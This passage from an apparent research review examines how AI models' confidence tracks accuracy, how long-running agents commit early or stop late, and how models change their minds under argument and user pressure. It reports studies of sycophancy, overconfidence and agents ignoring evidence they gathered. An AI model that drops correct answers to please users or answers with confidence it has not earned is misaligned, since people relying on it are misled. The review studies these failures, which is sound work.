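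*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the question more directly by comparing models' stated confidence with their accuracy at several depths of reasoning. On questions that the models got wrong at every depth, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini between the lowest and highest settings, and by 2 points for Claude. However, any increase in confidence raises calibration error on questions a model always gets wrong. If its confidence also rose on questions it got right, the improvement there could have offset or outweighed this increase. A model that is usually right may well become better calibrated overall as it grows more confident in all its answers.

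In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that calibration error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. However, they tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on only 47 questions, and its error kept falling from light to heavy reasoning (0.104, 0.050 and 0.015). These errors are also too low to be consistent with the paper's reported gap of more than 0.25 between confidence and accuracy.

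Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, ran a broader test with nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models 400 questions about statistics, such as how many people in a country have high blood pressure. Each answer had to include an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true figure. Most of the models answered at low, medium and high effort.

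The ranges should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but they did so between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. Greater effort made the ranges somewhat wider, but across all the models it did not significantly change how often they contained the true figure. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true figure 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

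Comparisons between effort levels need some care because models sometimes failed to answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, mostly because it used up its budget before it finished reasoning. The questions it did answer were probably easier than average, which would make low effort look better than it was.

These models were far too certain at every effort level. For a stopping rule, this is as bad as confidence that grows with thinking, because a model that starts out too certain will stop too soon. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the problem by adjusting the models' ranges afterward. They used 30% of the questions to measure how far each model's ranges missed the true figures, then widened its ranges for the remaining questions accordingly. Most models' ranges then contained the true figure close to 95% of the time. This works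 only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which is also true of Hume's advice to consult one's own record.

Hu and Zhang's team suggest that the models are so overconfident partly because training often rewards right answers and gives nothing for wrong ones. A model that guesses correctly gets the same reward whether it was 55% or 99% sure, so training does little to teach it the difference.

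### Overthinking

Some researchers worry more about wasted or harmful reasoning than about confidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines overthinking as redundant reasoning that makes performance worse. It describes research which found that when models reflect on an answer, they rarely change it. That could be entrenchment, but a good reasoner would also rarely change its answers if most of its first ones were right.

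Studies often find that shorter chains are more accurate, but cutting a long chain short may not help, because models write more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model checked claims most accurately when its reasoning was of medium length, but for the same reason warns against treating length as the cause. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* reports that when systems discard chains with low confidence, much of what they detect is length. A stopping rule based on confidence might therefore respond to how long the model has been writing rather than how good its evidence is.

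Experiments that change the length of the reasoning are more informative. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) made models less likely to produce certain words associated with overthinking. This shortened reasoning by about 9% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 23% in a version compressed to save memory. Accuracy rose by about two points in both. Both versions had been writing more than they needed to, but this doesn't show whether the extra text had made them more certain.

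### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tracks a model's confidence in its own answers through long reasoning and compares it with the truth while ruling out the other explanations. The newest models with published Martingale Scores appear to be the ones Akke and colleagues tested, but those models were receiving new data during the tests.

A better experiment would start with a few thousand questions whose answers become known only after the model's training ends, such as whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by June. Two separate copies of the model would each give a probability for every question before any reasoning. Other copies would then think for a minute, ten minutes or several hours, without looking anything up, and give a final probability. The researchers would assign the thinking time at random so that hard questions didn't get more of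 it than easy ones. They would also require an answer to every question.

The researchers would need two initial readings of the model's belief because each reading is noisy. They would use one to predict the change in belief and the other to measure it, so a random error in either reading couldn't create a slope by itself. The model would state its own probabilities, so no judge could be influenced by the end of the reasoning chain. Once the answers were known, the researchers could compare the slope with the change in calibration.

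| Slope | Calibration after longer reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Better | The first answers were too timid |
| Positive | Worse | Reasoning added confidence that the model hadn't earned |
| Negative | Better | The first answers were too bold |
| About zero | Poor at every length | The model was overconfident from the start |

The second result would mean that a model becomes less fit to decide when to stop the longer it thinks, so its developers should set a time limit or have something else decide. Under the fourth result, developers could keep a confidence threshold but would have to set it using the model's record of accuracy. For example, if a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and a rule stops it at 95%, three in ten of the answers the rule accepts will be wrong.

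## Do long-running AI agents settle on an answer too early?

An agent that searches and runs tests chooses which facts it sees next, so an early conclusion can keep it from finding the evidence that would correct it. By contrast, a model that settles on an answer early in a single chain of thought still has the same facts in its prompt at the end.

Suppose an agent takes over the well investigation with a credence of 0.70 that the factory is guilty. It could search for the factory's past safety violations. Most factories have some, so suppose it would find one at 90% of guilty factories and 80% of innocent ones. The agent should then still blame the factory whatever it finds. Or it could check whether the dry cleaner that used to stand next to the well used the same chemical. Suppose the chance that it did is 10% if the factory is guilty and 60% if it is innocent. This check has a 25% chance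 of lowering the agent's credence to 0.28, which would change its verdict, so the check is worth 11 if a correct verdict is worth 100. An agent that has already settled on the factory may never think of the dry cleaner, and after fifty searches it could have a long and accurate file on the factory and nothing about anyone else.

*DeepRewind* (2026) uses the term premature commitment for when an agent accepts a claim or rejects an alternative before gathering enough evidence. Some studies have found signs of it. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents had to work out simple equations by changing variables and observing the results. They tended to adopt a hypothesis early and read new evidence as supporting it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines bias at an earlier stage, when a model chooses which evidence to test.

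A bad first step can make an agent fail at the whole task. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts. Every planning strategy did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and every strategy failed when they forced a misleading one. Because the researchers chose these first moves, the result doesn't show how often agents make misleading ones on their own.

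### When repeated runs converge

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside the model for signs that it had settled on an answer. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, 100 questions that required looking up facts, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. At the fourth step of every run, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that it computes while producing its next word. For each question, they measured how similar these lists were across the ten runs and how much the runs varied in length.

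Questions with more similar states at step 4 tended to have less variable runs. The correlation was -0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. The correlation was stronger in a second model (-0.65).

Runs that have found the same documents will have similar hidden states because the model is reading similar text, so this similarity doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer by step 4. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability much better (-0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states had no detectable additional predictive value. The correlation between hidden-state similarity and variability also disappeared on the harder questions (-0.02), where premature commitment would matter most.

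Similar states also did not indicate a right answer. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the model nearly always got right with 21 that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The average similarity was 0.90 for the first group and 0.93 for the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

I would not rely heavily on that comparison. The model got 23 of the 100 questions wrong in every run, so it can't have been right more than 77% of the time. In a later test with more lenient marking, the same model was right 92% of the time, so some of its "confidently wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently. Whatever the exact figures, if the model reads the same misleading page in all ten runs, the runs will agree on a wrong answer.

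In the later test, Mehta and Datta told the agent at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy before going on. They gave other runs either a neutral message of the same length or no message. The instruction to commit made run lengths 28% less variable than the neutral message did. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral message and 92.3% with no message, so the agent became more consistent without becoming more accurate. The agent had little room to improve its accuracy, but Mehta and Datta still advise against using the instruction in general, because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

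A process can therefore settle without being correct, so ending runs once they agree has the same weakness as stopping when chains of thought agree. Mehta and Datta also never saw a run reject a correction, so they can't say whether any run settled too early.

### Answering while several answers are still possible

To call an answer premature, researchers need to know how much the agent's evidence supported it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which a computer can calculate this exactly. In one, an agent has to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. It lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, and one more lift would show which.

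The researchers tested three small models that can read images, and told them to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. Before each action, the agent wrote a line listing the answers it still considered possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". On turns when the evidence was insufficient and this line listed several possibilities, the untrained models answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

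Rewarding only final answers may contribute to overconfidence and encourage guessing, since an agent that guesses between two possible cups gets full marks half the time. Sin and colleagues instead had the simulator compute which answers were still consistent with the evidence at each turn, and rewarded the agent for acting sensibly given that evidence. When cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, lifting another cup scores about 0, while guessing cup 4 scores about -7, even if the cylinder is there.

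After this training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. They averaged 43% accuracy, compared with 29% for untrained models that wrote the same kind of line. Training on final answers alone slightly lowered the models' average accuracy. The table compares the new method with untrained models that wrote no such line. "Enough evidence" means that one answer had a probability of at least 95%, or, in the kitchen tasks, that the agent had seen everything the task required.

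| Test | Answered with enough evidence, untrained | Answered with enough evidence, trained | Accuracy gained by having more evidence | Accuracy gained at the same level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames (cups, Minesweeper and others) | 8% | 51% | 26.7 points | -8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds (puzzles seen through a small window) | 0.4% | 12% | 15.8 points | -2.8 points |
| RoboQuest (simulated kitchen tasks) | 36% | 74% | 31.8 points | 0.3 points |

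The trained agents did better because they waited for more evidence. They were no better at interpreting it, and in HiddenGames they were worse.

An agent can answer too early because it goes against its own belief or because it forms too firm a belief. Suppose cups 2 and 4 are both still possible. An agent that writes "cups 2, 4" and then answers "4" has judged the evidence correctly but given an answer that doesn't follow from it. If it writes only "cup 4", it has misjudged the evidence, and its answer follows from that mistake. Both failures were common. On the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the untrained models had already narrowed their written belief to a single answer in 38% to 72% of the cases where they answered too early.

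Training mostly fixed the first failure and made the agents less likely to narrow their list too soon, but it didn't help when they still did so. Once the line named a single answer, trained agents on the tabletop tasks gave an answer on about 79% of turns, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. Having the software question the untrained agents' first answers didn't help much either, since on these tasks they went back to gathering evidence in only 2% to 17% of cases.

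The written line may leave out some of what influences the agent's choice. It lists possibilities but not how likely the agent thinks each one is, so an agent that favoured cup 4 without writing that down would look more inconsistent than it was. In the cups game, that preference would still be unjustified, because the agent has seen no evidence that favours cup 4.

### Confidence in the middle of a search

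If agents often committed to a wrong answer early and kept it, their confidence halfway through a run might separate good runs from bad ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five open models on hard research questions, most of which required long web searches. The agents reported their confidence at every step.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well this confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence scored 0.85 at the end of a run but only about 0.60 at the halfway point, and it was still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Four measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better at the halfway point.

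Li and colleagues think this is because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 of them. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It started by searching for ambassadors and was 70% confident in that line of search, but then abandoned it. Two changes of direction later, it was 55% confident. Its confidence rose to 95% when it found Francis L. Bartels.

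This is evidence against the idea that agents generally stick to their first approach. But an agent can change its search terms without changing its favoured answer. The halfway analysis also left out runs with fewer than 11 steps, where an agent is most likely to have stopped too soon.

The agents were also far too confident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. Abandoning every run below 90% confidence at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but 36% of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. Applying the same threshold at the end would catch 76% of failures, and only 12% of the rejected runs would be successes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps.

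In coding tasks, by contrast, halfway scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and agents changed direction less often. A coding agent's early choices are harder to undo because it changes the files it works on, whereas searching the web doesn't change the web.

### How often false assumptions and ignored evidence cause failure

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 long agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run, and AI judges sorted the mistakes into types. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Many faulty actions therefore probably resulted from an earlier error.

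False assumptions and ignored evidence belong to the reasoning group, which accounts for 10.8% of all mistakes. Separate figures for each would be unreliable because the AI judges often disagreed about the finest categories. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted failures differently in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, where false assumptions, limited memory and forgotten instructions together made up 27.5% of failures.

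After making a mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, though the rate varied widely by type of task. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of those tasks, because a failing test would reveal the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%. An agent that blames the wrong polluter has no failing test to reveal its error, so it may be worse off than either.

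*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports higher figures from more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and never updated a belief in 71%. However, both percentages are of all runs, including successful ones. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine tasks with a known procedure, where they also did best, so some of the ignored evidence probably didn't matter. They ignored evidence less often (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

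In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault, and asked seven models to find the fault by experiment. In 91% of sessions where other faults could also explain the initial symptoms, agents ran at least one experiment that could distinguish the true fault from one of these alternatives. They still named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested its leading hypothesis in three ways, and all three results pointed elsewhere. It ran 14 more experiments and still gave that hypothesis as its answer.

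These agents failed because they struggled to work out what each possible fault would predict, not because an early conclusion had hidden the evidence from them. They chose informative experiments slightly more often than random selection would have (24% against 19%). When the researchers supplied the predictions for two rival faults, models reading a full record of experiments picked the right fault at least 88% of the time, compared with 51% to 74% without the predictions. The investigator made the same mistake with the groundwater survey and the factory's permit. With only 20 genes to test, though, an agent is likely to find the decisive result by accident, which is much less likely on the open web.

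### Searching after the answer is clear

Agents can also stop too late. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing evidence against a rival fault. Sessions with more experiments than usual for their model succeeded no more often than shorter ones (26% versus 29%). The agents hadn't understood their results, so they had reason to think the question was still open, but they would have done better to study those results than to run more experiments.

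The training that fixed hasty answers also made agents more likely to finish without answering. Sin and colleagues' trained agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for untrained ones. Almost all of these were Minesweeper games, in which the agents' moves rarely produced enough evidence. One model left 81 Minesweeper games unanswered, and in 44 of them its last ten turns had added no evidence. An agent should give its best available answer when further moves reveal nothing, but these agents hadn't learned to do that.

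The reward explains part of this. In the cups game, the penalty for guessing too early is about 37 times the penalty for a typical wasted step, so an agent learns to keep going when in doubt. That is reasonable when extra steps carry little penalty. On the tabletop tasks, an ideal player needs 2.5 steps on average, and the trained agents took 2.6 to 3.1. Untrained agents took fewer than one, so they stopped too early by much more than the trained agents ran over.

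Rahman and colleagues list both declaring a task done too soon and failing to stop as mistakes. These and other mistakes about when to finish make up only 2.7% of the total. That share understates their importance, because an agent can usually declare a task finished only once per run but can enter dozens of invalid commands.

### Measuring both errors in the same runs

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and none measured how often the same agent stops too early and too late on long tasks. Researchers could measure this by copying an agent as it works on tasks that take hundreds of steps and have checkable answers. At several points in each run, they would make a copy answer immediately. When the original decided to stop, they would record its answer and make another copy continue for, say, 50 more steps.

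Suppose the agent is right in 60% of runs when it stops by choice. If the copies that continue for 50 more steps are right in 80%, the agent is stopping too early, unless the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra steps. If those copies are also right in 60%, and so are the copies that had to answer 50 steps sooner, the agent could have stopped 50 steps sooner without losing accuracy. An agent might stop too early on hard questions and too late on easy ones, and an average could hide both errors, so the researchers should report results separately for each kind of question.

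They should also ask each copy for its probabilities before it answers. An agent that gives its answer a probability of 55% and stops anyway, with plenty of steps left, needs training like Sin and colleagues'. An agent that gives its answers a probability of 95% but is right 60% of the time is overconfident, and teaching it to act on its beliefs won't fix that.

The researchers could test whether early conclusions shut out evidence by planting a weak clue, such as a news report that the factory once paid a fine, in a random half of the runs. They would then count the later searches that could show whether the factory or the dry cleaner was responsible. If the runs with the clue had fewer such searches and wrongly blamed the factory more often, the early conclusion would have caused the additional errors.

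## Do AI systems change their minds for good reasons?

An agent can also fail by never settling. Suppose the agent investigating the well blames the factory after reading the laboratory's results, clears it after the consultant's report, and blames it again after a reply from the village's lawyer. Its verdict depends on which document it read last, so anyone who can add one more document can choose the verdict.

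Counting how often a model changes its answers doesn't show whether it changes them for good reasons. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each gets 80 right, and each changes 20 answers when somebody objects. One corrects all its mistakes and ends with 100 right, while the other abandons 20 right answers and ends with 60. A model that almost never changes its answers may have good grounds for them, or it may ignore objections.

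### Changes for the better and for the worse

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) counted the two kinds of change separately for eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They chose multiple-choice questions on which a model disagreed with another model and had initially been right about half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the other model's answer was right. They then presented the other answer to it in several ways. The last two columns of the table show the share of answers that would be right afterwards if a model started with 50% or 90% right, met an objection to every answer, and changed its mind at the measured rates.

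| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong one | Right afterwards, from 50% | Right afterwards, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat statement, such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 59% | 31% |
| The answer alone, with a request to assess it | 16% | 32% | 58% | 78% |
| The other model's full reasoning, with a request to assess it | 45% | 66% | 61% | 56% |
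| Both answers side by side, with a request to pick the better | 31% | 56% | 62% | 68% |

In every row, the models were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. But a model that starts with 90% of its answers right would end up with more right answers if it ignored every objection. The flat statement made models give up right answers almost five times as often as the bare answer did, though both contain the same information. Neither gives a reason to change an answer, so the models may have guessed that whoever made the flat statement had the answer key.

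The quality of the reasoning made some difference. Another model scored a sample of the arguments out of 25. On average, the rebuttal had scored 0.9 points higher than the models' own reasoning when they accepted it, and 2.6 points lower when they rejected it. These differences varied by six or seven points from case to case, so models must often have accepted the weaker argument.

### What a long session does to a model's views

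Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether a model's views change during a working session. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again with the whole session still in its context. They also tested its behaviour by giving it tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position.

In some sessions, two models from different families argued opposite sides of a debate. In others, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another. Both kinds used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In a third kind, the model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and in a fourth it researched similar topics on the web. The reading and research sessions used 51 survey questions about politics. Each table cell gives the percentage of stated beliefs that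 changed, then the percentage of tool choices that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
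| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Research changed models' stated beliefs far less than debate did, but the two used different questions, and models may hold firmer views on gun control than on an unfamiliar dilemma. Reading and research used the same questions, and reading changed more stated beliefs than research did in all six models. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

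A model's stated beliefs were an unreliable guide to its actions. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40% of its tool choices but only 25% of its stated beliefs, so checking only its stated beliefs would have missed much of the change.

The questions had no agreed answers, so these figures don't show that the models changed their minds for bad reasons. A good argument about a moral dilemma ought to influence a model's view. Comparing the persuasion techniques gives better evidence of why the models changed. Appeals to empathy changed 65.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, while information changed 72.7%. For Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 29.3% and 27.2%, and for the other two models the techniques had almost identical success rates. If the models had mainly been weighing facts, information should have had a larger advantage. The results suggest that much of the change came from ten rounds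 of disagreement, regardless of what the other model said.

GPT-5 may have had good reasons to change its conclusions. How a decision feels to the person it affects is relevant in many moral dilemmas, and a persuader who appeals to empathy can also mention facts. A useful comparison would be a persuader who simply insists for ten rounds without giving arguments. If GPT-5 changed its conclusions nearly as often, the content of the arguments can't have mattered much.

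In a related test, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey topic, up to 200 of them, and had Grok 4 read the rest. With a selection of conservative texts, it changed its answers in 90% of cases after reading the full text and in 83% to 90% after reading the version with sentences blanked out. They conclude that the general slant of a text matters more than its specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed its answers in 90% of cases after reading only 50 of the relevant sentences, so for these texts either the slant or the information seems to have been enough.

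GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The studies of newer models described below use one or two exchanges, so they can't show whether a current model would keep its views through ten rounds.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

A model also reads its own earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right, both made up. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some cases and hid it in others.

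Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the choice raised its confidence by about 0.21, although the choice contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. So Gemma favoured answers it took to be its own, rather than just anchoring on any visible answer. This bias may also contribute to belief entrenchment in long chains of thought.

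Yet Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. When there are only two options, a reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With an adviser who was right 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, Gemma should have stopped switching once its confidence passed that same percentage. With its first answer hidden, it switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. Advice that is right half the time carries no information here, so it shouldn't have moved Gemma at all. Across all the accuracy levels, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the right effect.

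These two faults can coexist because one comes from the model seeing its own answer and the other from hearing disagreement. Suppose Gemma is 0.75 confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall by 0.19, to 0.56. When its answer is hidden, its confidence falls 2.6 times as far as it should, to about 0.27, and it switches answers. When its answer is visible, Kumaran and colleagues found that the disagreement has about twice the effect it should, but seeing the answer adds 0.21 to Gemma's confidence, so Gemma ends near 0.59 and keeps its answer.

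In this example, the two errors almost cancel out by luck, leaving Gemma close to the right confidence. If it is shown its own answer and nobody disagrees, it becomes overconfident, and if a summary of its notes omits the answer, it will probably change its answer at the next objection. GPT-4o made both errors too.

### Two advocates and a judge

Courts need decision-makers who are persuaded by the quality of an argument rather than the skill of the speaker. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 real cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote short arguments for each side. The researchers randomly assigned these advocates to the two sides, so each would have won about half the time if the judges had based their decisions only on the cases.

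The stronger advocates won 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the judges were large closed models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro), the stronger advocate won 66% to 79% of cases in the most one-sided pairings. The order of the two sides has no legal significance, but reversing it changed the verdict in 11% of trials for the most consistent judges and 58% for the least consistent.

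GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least steady judge. When Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument against its initial view, it changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% for GPT-5.1. It had seemed the hardest to persuade on the main test, where the advocates' skill had the least effect on its verdicts, because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

The researchers also tried to separate legal substance from style. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case, and had each argue against a copy of the same model without the summary. The better-informed advocate won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Two law graduates compared the advocates' arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each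 other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard, but the AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't look for.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports something similar outside the law. Models' judgments of which arguments would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with what had persuaded people. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. People don't always reason well either, but it is a concern if models undervalue novelty, because a new consideration is often the best reason to reopen a question.

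Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test gives mixed support for Kumaran's finding in newer models. When the conversation included the model's own earlier verdict, GPT-5.1 changed its mind less often, as Gemma had. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its mind much more often, in 55% to 66% of trials with the verdict, compared with 11% to 18% without it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The verdict made it clear that the user was disagreeing with the model, not just presenting an argument.

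### Agreeing with the user

A model may change its answer because a user is displeased or because the user has provided evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested these separately in four small open models. When a model was right, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, they gave it a note containing relevant evidence. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 71% of its right answers under pressure without evidence and corrected 61% of its wrong ones with evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17% and corrected 54%. Qwen was therefore much better at distinguishing pressure from evidence, although it changed its answers less often in both conditions.

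Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured smaller shifts in 18 models, many of them recent. They wrote prompts in which the user seemed to believe or doubt a claim, and removed any that contained new evidence. The score is the shift in the reply's support for the claim as a percentage of the shift in the user's apparent belief, with both measured in log-odds. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and GLM-5.2 scored 28. At a score of 28, raising the user's apparent belief from 50% to 90% would move the reply's support from 50% to about 65%.

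Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70, even though the researchers kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim mattered. A village official who asks an agent to draft a letter about the factory's pollution may therefore get less resistance than one who asks whether the factory is to blame.

A low score does not by itself show good judgment because, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge, a model that never updated on anything would also score low. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found signs of this problem by varying who endorsed an answer. For half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right. Claude Opus 5 followed a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the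 suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus still followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

Opus may have had good reason to hold firm on some of these questions. If it was 99% sure of one of two answers and a source that is right nine times in ten disagreed, it should still have been 92% sure. The same reasoning justifies holding firm on questions it got wrong only if it was also very sure of those answers, and in that case the problem was its confidence.

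The four recent models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers more often sided with the source. Whether the user would see the reply made little difference. This suggests that sycophancy about facts comes less from flattery than from giving the user's opinion too much weight as evidence.

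In two small open models, sycophancy and useful updating also seem to depend on some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues zeroed the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models agreed with mistaken users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Training against sycophancy can have the same side effect.

### Keeping questions open or setting arguments aside

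These results give some support to setting certain arguments aside. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and switches whenever an objection convinces it. Its accuracy will rise only if the share of its wrong answers that it corrects is more than nine times the share of its right answers that it gives up. In Kim and Khashabi's study, that ratio was below two for every way of presenting the other answer. A model that is often wrong has more to gain from being open to objections, as the investigators with a poor record did.

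A fallibilist can reply that switching outright is the wrong response to an argument like this. When GPT-4.1 read another model's full reasoning, it gave in 49% of the time if it had been wrong and 23.5% if it had been right. So when a rebuttal convinces GPT-4.1, that is evidence against its original answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Assuming one of the two answers is right, if it was 90% confident, it should fall to 81% and keep its answer, and if it was 60% confident, it should fall to 42% and switch. This is Fantl's calculation using measured figures instead of guesses, and it leaves every question open. But it also implies that some systems should ignore their own sense of being convinced. Kim and Khashabi found that Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the flat statement about 98% of the time whether it had been right or wrong, so its change of mind was no evidence about which answer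 was right.

A fairer test of the dispute would be to give a current model the most persuasive arguments available, for both right and wrong answers, on questions where it already does well. A rise in accuracy would favour keeping such questions open, while a fall would favour setting them aside, provided accuracy also fell when the model compared the arguments side by side in a fresh session.

Even a single model may change its mind for better reasons in some subjects than in others. Under bare pressure, the Gemma model that Ma and colleagues tested gave up 20% of its right answers in mathematics but 96% in fact-checking. It would therefore have much more reason to distrust its changes of mind in fact-checking than in mathematics, just as Scott Alexander distrusts his own changes of mind about ancient history.

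## How openness to persuasion can be trained and tested

A model is open to persuasion if it changes its conclusions only in response to arguments, and in proportion to their strength. A model that gives up 96% of its right answers when pressured without being given an argument doesn't meet this definition. A good test therefore has to measure three abilities separately: changing a conclusion in response to sound arguments, keeping it despite unsound ones, and changing it by the right amount.

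### A test built around one claim

Suppose an AI system is 70% confident that a factory polluted a well. Testers start many identical copies from this point and keep them separate, so that what one copy hears can't affect another. They then give each copy one of six experiences.

1. It reads a report that the original laboratory test came back negative, along with the test's error rates. Its credence should fall to 0.40.
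2. It reads a report of the same length and polish, except that the vials came from an unrelated well in another village. Its credence should stay at 0.70.
3. A user insists several times that the factory is innocent and gives no reason. Its credence should again stay at 0.70.
4. It learns of a positive result and then a negative one from an independent repeat of the test. Its credence should end at 0.64.
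5. It learns of the same two results in the opposite order, and should also end at 0.64.
6. It reads the negative report, and the laboratory then withdraws it because of a labelling mistake. Its credence should return to 0.70.

The table shows invented results for three systems.

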